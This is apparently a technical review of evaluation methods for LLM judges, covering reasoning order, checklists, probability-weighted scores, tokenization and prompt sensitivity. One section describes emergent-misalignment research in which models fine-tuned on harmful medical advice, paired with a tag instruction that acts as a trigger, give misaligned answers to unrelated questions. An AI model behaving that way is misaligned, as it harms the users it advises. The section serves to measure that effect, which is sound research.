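Chiang and Lee advise always asking the judge to explain or analyse. The case for this is weaker with newer models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested GPT-4o on open-ended tasks with hand-written rubrics and reference answers, averaging five scores per item. With both the rubric and the reference answer in the prompt, the correlation with human ratings was 0.666 when the judge reasoned first and 0.664 when it gave only a score. With neither in the prompt, the correlation was 0.487 with reasoning and 0.422 without it.

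Reasoning therefore seems to help most when the prompt doesn't explain what the scores mean. This may be why it helped so much in Chiang and Lee's experiment, where the coherence rubric did not say what separates a 2 from a 4. But their judge was also a weaker model, and the two studies aren't enough to separate the effects of the rubric and the model.

Whether the reasoning should come before or after the score depends on the judge. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) showed in *LLM as a Scorer* that the order can change how severe the scores are. They had four GPT models rate sets of flawed dialogues from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning severe problems. In one output format, a 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. A later version averaged 7.54 and 7.69, respectively. The study had no human ratings to show which order was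 better, but anyone who changes the order halfway through a project could mistake the shift in scores for a change in quality.

Two studies from 2026 support putting the score first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* used OLMo2-32B, an open-weight model, to judge hundreds of thousands of short texts. The model's scores agreed better with human annotators when the prompt asked for the score before the explanation. This also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10.

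The other study, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), compared a critique before the verdict, a critique after it and no critique. Two fairly small judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each item of a rubric. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Compared with putting the critique first, it raised the true-pass rate and lowered the true-fail rate, so the judges also became more willing to pass answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have improved because a weak judge that starts with a critique can make a mistake in it and then stick to that mistake in its verdict.

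The "correct" verdicts in this study came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so its accuracy figures measure agreement with other model judges, not with people. Critiques supported the verdict more often when they came after it, but this agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right, because a model can write a convincing defence of a wrong one.

Asking for an explanation does not reliably make scores more consistent either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were generally less consistent on easy comparisons when they had to give a verdict without explaining it. On hard comparisons, removing the explanation made Qwen3-30B much less consistent, but a few of the strongest judges held steady or improved slightly.

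*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* measured how much seven judges' scoring of Topical-Chat varied when the prompt contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Across the seven judges and five criteria, chain-of-thought prompting reduced the variation in 12 cases and increased it in 22 compared with a detailed prompt alone, so the figures don't support the paper's claim that it made scoring more stable. Llama 4 Maverick's scores varied less on four of the five criteria, while those of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied more on all five.

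Many current models also reason before writing anything the user sees, so a "scores ONLY" form doesn't stop them from reasoning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing this reasoning had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

### Guidance written by models and by people

There is less evidence on whether G-Eval's steps help newer judges. *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) compared G-Eval with a plain judge that reasons before scoring, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. On SummEval, G-Eval had the higher Spearman correlation for coherence (0.54 against 0.50 with GPT-4o-mini, and 0.61 against 0.56 with Llama) and for fluency (0.31 against 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini, and 0.41 against 0.33 with Llama). This is the reverse of what Chiang and Lee found with GPT-3.5. But G-Eval used both its steps and its probability-weighted score, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

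Direct comparisons between model-written and human-written steps are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from giving the judge a checklist of what a good answer to a particular question must contain. A model-written checklist can be better than none. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 71.3 across ten test results with checklists from GPT-4.1 mini, and 64.9 without them. Nearly half of that gain came from a single test, where the score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. On another test, the checklists lowered the score from 89.6 to 79.6.

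Checklists written by human experts can help judges much more than checklists the judges write themselves. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no requirements for each question without seeing the answers. GPT-5.1 picked the preferred answer 51.5% of the time without a checklist, 54.6% with one it had written itself and 82.9% with the experts' version. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the experts' checklists than with the judges' own.

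One question in the set asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' checklist requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's checklist covers the arithmetic instead, so the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. Such omissions were common, as five methods of generating checklists recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' requirements. Most of the items these methods produced matched none of the experts'.

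Generating more checklists did not close the gap between generated checklists and the experts' list. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four generated checklists and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two requirements drawn at random from the experts' list, compared with 58.0% with a full checklist it generated itself.

These gaps are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose difficult pairs, in many of which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. But other work points the same way. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics tend to be generic and underspecified, and that showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions improves them. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on its own rubrics, which brought its evaluations closer to those based on expert rubrics.

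The model's task is easier in G-Eval than in RubricBench because a person has already written the rubric and the model only has to turn it into a procedure. The model can still add a requirement that doesn't belong. For example, its steps for judging coherence included checking whether the summary covers the article's key points.

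## Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

G-Eval also adds a probability-weighted score. This changes only how the software turns the judge's answer into a number, so unlike the evaluation steps, it doesn't require changing the prompt. The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the steps, but it needs token probabilities, which some of the newest models don't provide.

### The formula

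Let p(s) be the probability that the judge's next token is the score s. The probability-weighted score is

score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s),

where both sums run over the allowed scores only.

Suppose a judge rates two summaries from 1 to 5. For the first, it assigns a 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 4. For the second, it assigns 60% to a 3 and 40% to a 2. The most likely score is 3 for both, so they tie, but the averages weighted by probability are 3.4 and 2.6.

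Liu and colleagues' formula does not divide by the total probability of the score tokens, Σ p(s), so it gives the correct average only if that total is 1. If 10% of the probability goes to another token, such as "The", the first summary's sum drops from 3.4 to 3.06, even though the ratio between the probabilities of 3 and 4 is unchanged. Dividing by Σ p(s) restores the 3.4.

Taking a mean assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It also hides how spread out the probabilities are. A text gets a weighted score of 3 whether the judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 or puts all of it on 3, so anyone choosing texts for a human to check should also look at the spread.

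### Estimating the probabilities from samples

Liu and colleagues estimated the weighted score by sampling 20 answers per item from GPT-4. The standard error of this estimate is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the score distribution and n is the number of samples.

For the first summary above, σ is 0.49, so the standard error with 20 samples is 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish 3.4 from 2.6 almost every time. But suppose the judge gives a third summary a 70% probability of a 3 and a 30% probability of a 4, for a true weighted score of 3.3. With 20 samples each, the first and third summaries would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in five and tie about one time in ten. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

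Sampling can also miss unlikely scores. A score with a probability of 5% has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 samples. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since scoring SummEval's 1,600 summaries on four criteria this way requires 128,000 answers.

### Scores that span several tokens

The formula works without changes only if every score is a single token. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked how a list of possible judges tokenize numbers. Llama 3.1 70B and the OpenAI models they could check write any whole number up to 100 as one token. The Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits.

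If a judge splits numbers into digits, it writes 85 as "8" followed by "5", so the probability of the first token covers 8 as well as everything from 80 to 89. The probability of 85 is p("8") · p("5" after "8"), and getting the whole distribution requires running the model again after each plausible first digit. A scale from 0 to 9 is easier to use because each score is a single digit, and Domingues and colleagues set this range as the limit for these models.

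The software also has to find the right token. *ReGround* (2026) asks a model to answer A or B to indicate whether a passage of a paper helps to answer a reviewer's comment. Because a tokenizer may produce "A" with or without a space in front, the software strips spaces before matching. It then looks for the last A or B in the output and repeats the request if there is none.

### G-Eval's test without the weighting

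Liu and colleagues scored SummEval with and without the weighting. The table shows the average correlations they report.

| | Spearman, weighted | Spearman, unweighted | Kendall, weighted | Kendall, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.317 |
| GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.502 | 0.418 | 0.446 |

The weighting raised the Spearman correlation for both models, but much more for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. The printed averages of 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and 0.514 for GPT-4 are too low, so the true gains are probably slightly larger, at about 0.06 for GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for GPT-4.

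With GPT-4, however, the Kendall correlation was higher on all four criteria without the weighting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement. They warn against comparing the unweighted figures with those of other metrics.

For example, suppose people rank the two summaries in each of 100 pairs, and a judge that gives whole-number scores ties 50 of the pairs. Of the other 50, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong. Under the usual correction for ties, the Kendall correlation is (45 − 5)/√(50 × 100), or 0.57. The weighted score then breaks the 50 ties, getting 30 right and 20 wrong, and the correlation becomes (75 − 25)/100, or 0.50. The correlation falls even though the judge now orders 75 pairs correctly instead of 45, because the pairs it had tied are harder.

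### The mean against the most likely score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a much larger test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used four judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for judging. Each judge had to identify the better of two answers in RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, which cover chat, safety and reasoning, and in 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

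Each judge worked in three ways: scoring one answer at a time from 1 to 9, scoring both answers in one prompt, and simply naming the better answer. Each did so with and without a short explanation before the verdict. With RewardBench divided into four parts and MT-Bench as a fifth, that makes 120 cases, and the mean beat the most likely score in 92 of them. (The cases share judges and texts, so they are far from 120 independent tests.)

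The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, when the judges scored one answer at a time.

| | Reasoning first, most likely score | Reasoning first, mean | No reasoning, most likely score | No reasoning, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

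Almost all of the mean's gain comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean chose correctly on 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking ties adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, close to the 4.0-point gain in the table. Where the most likely scores did not tie, they were about as accurate as the mean.

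A finer scale does not remove the ties if the software still takes the most likely score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's tie rate rose slightly, from 17% to 20%. The model gives round numbers much higher probabilities than their neighbours. In one setting, multiples of 5 averaged 0.036 each, and the numbers next to them only 0.002. When the mean score was rounded to a whole number instead, the finer scale reduced ties from 16% to 3%.

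The best alternative to the mean that was tested subtracts a penalty for downside uncertainty from the mean, so a text with some chance of a very low score loses points. It reached 88.4% with GPT-4o, compared with 88.0% for the plain mean, a gain hardly worth the extra complication.

Probabilities also help when a pairwise judge favours one position. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first, but 0.4 when B comes first. Counting only the verdicts gives a tie, because the judge picks A once and B once. Averaging the probabilities gives A 0.65, so A wins. For Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning and three possible verdicts, averaging before choosing a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

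The method's software records the minimum score of 1 when it finds no valid score in a judge's output. This is risky to copy because a formatting failure then counts as a terrible answer. Repeating the request, as *ReGround* does, is safer.

The judges in this study are old, but newer results for small models are similar. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested six open-weight judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters on tasks including summarization, dialogue and translation. In most of their runs, the mean score had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than the most likely score did. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the weighted score by default.

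### Why reasoning first can hurt

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when they used the mean of the score distribution, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring cases. They attribute this to reasoning narrowing the distribution. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the average standard deviation was 0.103 of the scale's length without reasoning and 0.039 with it. On a scale from 1 to 9, that is a drop from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The mean is then nearly the same as the most likely score, so using it helps less.

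This happens because the judge could have written many explanations r, each leading to different probabilities. Its overall probability for a score is

p(s) = Σ p(r) · p(s after r).

A single explanation gives only one of the terms p(s after r). If half the possible explanations lead to a 2 and half to a 4, the overall mean is 3, but in any one run the judge puts nearly all its probability on either 2 or 4.

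The smaller judges did need to reason when naming the better of two answers. Without reasoning, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o improved on RewardBench, from 88.6% to 90.5%, but got slightly worse on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi think that comparing two texts is a harder task, so reasoning helps a small model more than the loss of spread in its probabilities hurts it. Having the small judges score both answers in one prompt mostly removed their need to reason.

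These results seem to contradict Chiang and Lee, who found that GPT-3.5 agreed with people much better when it analysed a summary before rating it. The studies differ in several ways, but the most important difference is probably how they read the score. Chiang and Lee averaged the scores from 20 sampled analyses, which covered many possible explanations. Wang, Zhang and Choi generated one explanation by choosing the most likely token at each step, then read the probabilities after it. They name the lack of repeated runs as a limitation.

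Chiang and Lee's analysis-first correlations fell at lower temperatures, which fits this account because a lower temperature makes the analyses more alike. The smaller number of samples may also have contributed to the fall.

The studies also used different measures. Chiang and Lee correlated scores with human ratings of a single quality, such as coherence, while Wang, Zhang and Choi counted how often the judge correctly picked the better of two answers overall. A judge can improve on one measure without improving on the other. The models and baselines differed as well, and Chiang and Lee's baseline, the "scores ONLY" form, did unusually badly with GPT-3.5.

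The conflict is small for GPT-4o. Reasoning raised its RewardBench accuracy by 1.1 points when the software took the most likely score and lowered it by 0.6 points when the software took the mean. Someone who can afford only one short call per text should probably ask for the score alone and take the mean, while someone who wants the judge to reason should run it several times and average the results. Neither study compared these two options on the same data, so it is unclear which is better for the money.

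### When a judge's scores contradict its comparisons

A judge may score answer A higher than answer B and then prefer B when it sees them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and a harder set called ArenaHard. It counts a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison disagree, including when only one of them is a tie.

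The TrustJudge method asks the judge for a score on a 100-point scale, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the average to a five-point scale. The table shows the percentage of pairs in conflict for three ways of scoring.

| | Whole-number score | G-Eval-style weighting | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
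| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from the weighting that G-Eval already used. TrustJudge's additions lower the conflict rate by a further 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

Some of the improvement also comes from how the measure treats ties. If two answers both score 4 but the judge prefers one in the comparison, the pair counts as a conflict. Even breaking ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. With GPT-4o, however, more than a fifth of the pairs still conflict, so ties are not the only cause.

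The benefit of weighting varies with the task. In a smaller test with three judges, it did not help on mathematics questions, perhaps because answers are usually right or wrong, which leaves fewer fine differences to measure. The average conflict rate on these questions was 19.4% with whole-number scores, 20.1% with G-Eval's weighting and 19.6% with TrustJudge.

The one reasoning model in the study, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, did far worse than the ordinary version. Its conflict rate was 58.8% with whole-number scores and 49.3% with TrustJudge. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. The model is small and dates from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

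The formula printed in the paper has two errors, so copying it would give wrong scores. First, it applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, which all lie between 0 and 1, so the weights come out nearly equal. On a scale from 1 to 100, putting all the probability on 100 gives a score of 51.3, and putting it all on 1 gives 49.7. Second, the conversion to a five-point scale multiplies by 4/99 without shifting the result, so 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, so the published results may come from a correct version. Weighting each score by its probability and dividing by Σ p(s) avoids the nearly equal weights.

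### Use in research on emergent misalignment

Probability-weighted scores are now common in AI safety research on emergent misalignment. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. To measure this effect, researchers ask the trained model open-ended questions and have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100.

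Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, follows the usual procedure. GPT-4o scores each answer for alignment and for coherence, and the software takes the mean of the number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

Saxena trained three models on harmful medical advice, always paired with an instruction to write the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models then answered eight questions 50 times each. Between 12.2% and 22.8% of answers were misaligned when the prompt included the instruction, compared with at most 1% when it didn't. A difference that large would probably show up under any reasonable way of reading the scores.

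Smaller differences might not, because the cut-off turns a fine-grained score back into a yes or no. Suppose the judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 50. The most likely score, 20, counts as misaligned, but the mean, 32, does not. A researcher interested only in the cut-off could instead report the probability that the score is below 30, which is 60% here.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on the judge. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) had two judges score the same 100 answers from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini gave a 0 or a 10 in 81% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 39%. Their rankings agreed fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60, but the same cut-off would select different answers for each judge.

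Domingues and colleagues extend the method to refusals. Their judge answers with a number from 0 to 100 or the word REFUSAL, and the software reads the probabilities of the first token. If the numbers and REFUSAL have a total probability below 0.25, it sets the answer aside as unreadable. If REFUSAL is more likely than all the numbers combined, the answer counts as a refusal. Otherwise the score is the mean of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

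Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.30 to a refusal, 0.50 to a score of 20, 0.10 to a score of 50 and the rest to other tokens. The probabilities of the two scores total 0.60, so the answer does not count as a refusal, and its score is (0.50 × 20 + 0.10 × 50)/0.60 = 25. Without dividing by 0.60, the score would be 15.

### Which models still disclose their probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Commercial models provide less access to these probabilities, and access has declined among OpenAI's models. Domingues and colleagues tried to use 15 of them as judges in 2026, with the following results.

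| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | The 20 most likely tokens |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | None, whatever the reasoning setting |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | At most the 5 most likely tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | The request is rejected |

Five tokens are enough for a scale from 1 to 5 if all five are scores, but on a scale from 0 to 100 they can give a misleading average. Suppose the five most likely scores are between 60 and 80, with a combined probability of 0.80 and a mean of 71, while the other 0.20 is spread thinly over scores that average 30. The true weighted score is about 63, but the software would calculate 71 from the top five alone.

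Some of the GPT-5 models returned fewer than five tokens when the remaining probabilities were very small. Sometimes they returned only the refusal token, so Domingues and colleagues could not tell a real refusal from an answer whose score was still recoverable. They excluded these models for that reason, not because the models judged badly.

A yes-or-no verdict needs only two tokens, so a short list matters less. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This gives a continuous score, whereas printed verdicts would produce many ties. If one of the two tokens is missing from the list, *ReGround* uses the probability of the verdict the model printed.

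When a model's probabilities aren't available, evaluators can sample it repeatedly or choose another judge. Sampling works with any model that allows a temperature above zero, but a reasoning model has to generate its reasoning again for each sample. Domingues and colleagues chose other judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, both well behind current models.

Switching to a judge that gives token probabilities is probably a mistake if that judge is much weaker. In the RewardBench results, the choice of model mattered more than the way of reading the score. GPT-4o's most likely score was right 84.0% of the time without reasoning, while the best small judge reached only 79.3% with the mean.

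## Rewording the instructions: how often the verdict changes

A judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the request, even when the model and the way of reading its score are fixed. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" mean the same thing, so they should produce the same verdict. Counting how often the verdicts differ overstates prompt sensitivity, though, because judges also change their verdicts when the prompt stays the same.

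### Separating wording from noise

Suppose a judge answers YES to a particular statement 90% of the time and NO 10% of the time, however its instructions are worded. Any two runs will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If a researcher uses a different wording for each run, rewording will seem to change the verdict 18% of the time, even though it has no effect.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict for that question. A minority of questions produced most of the disagreement, and the median rate per question was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Some of the disagreement is position bias, because the order of the two answers varied at random between runs. At temperature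 0, the two judges' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt with the same meaning, and it changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Wording may not explain all of these changes, because each majority came from only 20 runs and could have changed by chance on a close question. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it differed in more than wording.

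Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, remove the noise by subtraction. They send each item to the judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another, and calculate

change = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement.

For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence score under both wordings for 79.2% of summaries, compared with 99.8% when it got an identical prompt twice. Rewording therefore lowered this judge's agreement by about 21 percentage points, and almost none of its disagreement came from random variation between runs.

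### Results for 25 judges

The JudgeSense benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, all with existing human labels. The judge decides whether 250 statements are true, scores 250 SummEval summaries for coherence, picks the more relevant of two passages for a medical search query in 250 cases (drawn from 50 queries), and picks the better of two chatbot answers in 130 cases. Each task has five wordings of its instructions, and each item gets two of them.

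Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from eight developers, all but one at temperature 0. They included no OpenAI models because their only means of access to them did not disclose its sampling settings. The table shows the average loss of agreement.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
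| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The last column shows whether the loss is reliably larger than 0.02, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important in practice. All four tasks pass this test if the judges are treated as independent. But seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one developer share training data and methods, so their similar results are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. When the test groups judges by developer, only coherence and factuality pass. Preference narrowly misses, with a p-value of 0.042 that rises to 0.083 after correcting for the four tasks tested. The 0.02 threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since the researchers chose it after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only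 coherence would pass.

Much of the large loss for coherence comes from its five-point scale, which leaves more room for small shifts than a two-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged 4 and 5 into "high" and the other scores into "low", the loss fell by 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest of the four, but only about 1.3 times the loss for factuality. Most disagreements on the full scale were by only one point.

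The coherence prompts are also very short. They label 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, but they don't define coherence or describe the scores in between. A judge with a full rubric might be less sensitive to rewording, so these losses may not occur with a G-Eval prompt.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

The subtraction has a drawback, which is easiest to see in symbols. Let p(k) and q(k) be the probabilities that the judge gives verdict k under the first and second wording. If the runs are independent, the expected agreement across wordings is Σ p(k)q(k), and the expected repeat agreement is the average of Σ p(k)² and Σ q(k)². The difference between them is

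change = −½ Σ [p(k) − q(k)]².

Suppose a judge assigns a summary a 60% probability of a 3 and a 40% probability of a 4 under one wording, and the other wording reverses these. At temperature 0, the judge always returns a 3 for the first wording and a 4 for the second, so the loss is 1, the maximum. At temperature 1, the loss is only ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04. The wording has the same effect on the model in both cases, but random sampling at temperature 1 hides most of it.

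A small loss can be misleading when a judge is inconsistent even on identical prompts. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had the smallest loss on coherence of any judge, 0.002, because it agreed with itself on only 63.0% of identical prompts and 62.8% of reworded ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude any result with repeat agreement below 0.90, which removes 11 of 98 results. The exclusions raise the average loss for coherence, which would otherwise be 0.158.

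Software around the model can also add noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program for running models as agents, which sent the items in batches of fifty. On coherence, agreement across wordings dropped from 0.792 to 0.560, and repeat agreement dropped further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The loss is the difference between the two, so it fell from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less consistent. Anyone reporting the loss should therefore report repeat agreement too, and measure both in the software that will run the judge.

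(The example with 60% and 40% also suggests that a probability-weighted score would be less sensitive to rewording than a printed one, since the mean moves only from 3.4 to 3.6. JudgeSense recorded only printed verdicts, so it can't confirm this.)

### Model size and stability

Larger models were not reliably more stable. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the losses on factuality were 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044, and those on relevance were 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036. On coherence, only the largest model had repeat agreement above 0.90, and its loss was 0.272, well above the average. Three models from one family are too few to establish how size affects stability, but these results give no reason to expect that a larger judge will fix the instability.

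The losses still depend heavily on the choice of judge. On coherence, they ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. A stable judge is not necessarily accurate, and few judges were accurate on this task. Only six of the 25 matched the human coherence score more than 40% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it 35% of the time.

### What the first version got wrong

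Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious errors. The researchers had described its 75 items as coming from existing benchmarks, but they had written the items directly into the code. In every pairwise item, the correct answer came first, so a judge that always chose A looked both accurate and perfectly stable.

A third error made judges look less stable than they were. One wording asked whether a response contained factual errors, which reversed the meaning of YES and NO. A judge that answered both wordings correctly was therefore counted as contradicting itself. The disagreement was almost identical for every judge, which suggested that the benchmark was at fault.

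The old version also concluded that the task affects stability more than the judge does. It had tested only three judges, which were all from Anthropic and behaved alike. With 25 judges, the two effects are about the same size, and the researchers retracted the claim.

In the new version, both wordings in each pair use the same answer format and meanings of YES and NO. But no person has independently checked that both wordings call for the same judgement, so some of the measured loss could come from small differences in meaning.

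### Whether prompt sensitivity is real

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from how researchers score the answers. If a model answers "four" and the scoring program accepts only "4", a correct answer counts as wrong. A new prompt wording that leads the model to write "four" more often will then seem to make it less accurate.

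One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the questions. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings under a rigid scoring method, which compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5 when a language-model judge compared the answers with the correct ones instead. The rankings of four models also became much more consistent, with the average rank correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, using a judge made almost no difference.

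This is good evidence that rigid scoring can exaggerate sensitivity. But Hua and colleagues reworded the questions given to the models being tested and did not change the judge's own instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that a judge may remove one source of instability from a benchmark and still be sensitive to its own prompt. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* also had only the easy task of deciding whether an answer matched a known correct one.

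Even the human check in that study found that wording affected whether some answers were correct. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some wordings and wrong under others. Average accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change, because answers that become correct offset those that become wrong.

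Bellibatlu and colleagues also argue that rigid matching can't inflate their results, because their judges choose from a few fixed labels. This is only partly true, since their software counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 33% of prompts with one wording and 12% with the other, and the researchers do not treat its loss as evidence of sensitivity. The objection doesn't apply to the coherence result, because fewer than 1% of any judge's coherence answers were unreadable.

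### Verdicts change more than overall agreement with people

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) also found large effects with five judges, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. They wrote four new versions of each judge prompt, and people rated the versions 76 out of 100 for setting the same task.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but for more than two sets of verdicts. It was 0.89 when the judges got the same prompt five times at a temperature near 0, and averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. (The paper's text gives 0.24, but its breakdown by judge and task averages 0.40.) Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating the identical prompt gave the judges a kappa of only 0.39, so sampling noise can change verdicts about as much as rewording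 does.

The judges' correlation with human ratings hardly changed. On three datasets, the original prompt and the best of the five differed by 0.02 or less, and no wording was best on all three. A researcher who wants high agreement with people across a whole dataset has little to gain from trying synonyms. The wording matters more to someone who acts on single verdicts, such as a company that blocks any reply its judge fails.

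Rewording the instructions can also change how similar systems rank. Subasic and colleagues used the five wordings to rank four models. On one set of factual questions, models changed places in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, but on a set of dialogues the ranking never changed. Each ranking used only 100 items, so a few different verdicts could reorder models of similar quality. Developers comparing two versions of a product should at least keep the judge's wording fixed and check a narrow win with a second wording.

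### Why averaging has a limit

The main remedy is to average several scores from repeated runs, different wordings or different models. This helps less when the scores have the same errors.

Suppose there are m scores, each with an error of mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the average contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, all divided by m²:

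variance = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Adding scores shrinks the second term but leaves the first, ρσ², untouched. With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. The effective number of votes is the number of independent scores that would give the same variance:

effective votes = m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

| Error correlation | 3 scores | 9 scores | Unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|---|
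| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero. If every judge scores half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high, no matter how many judges there are.

### Averaging repeated runs

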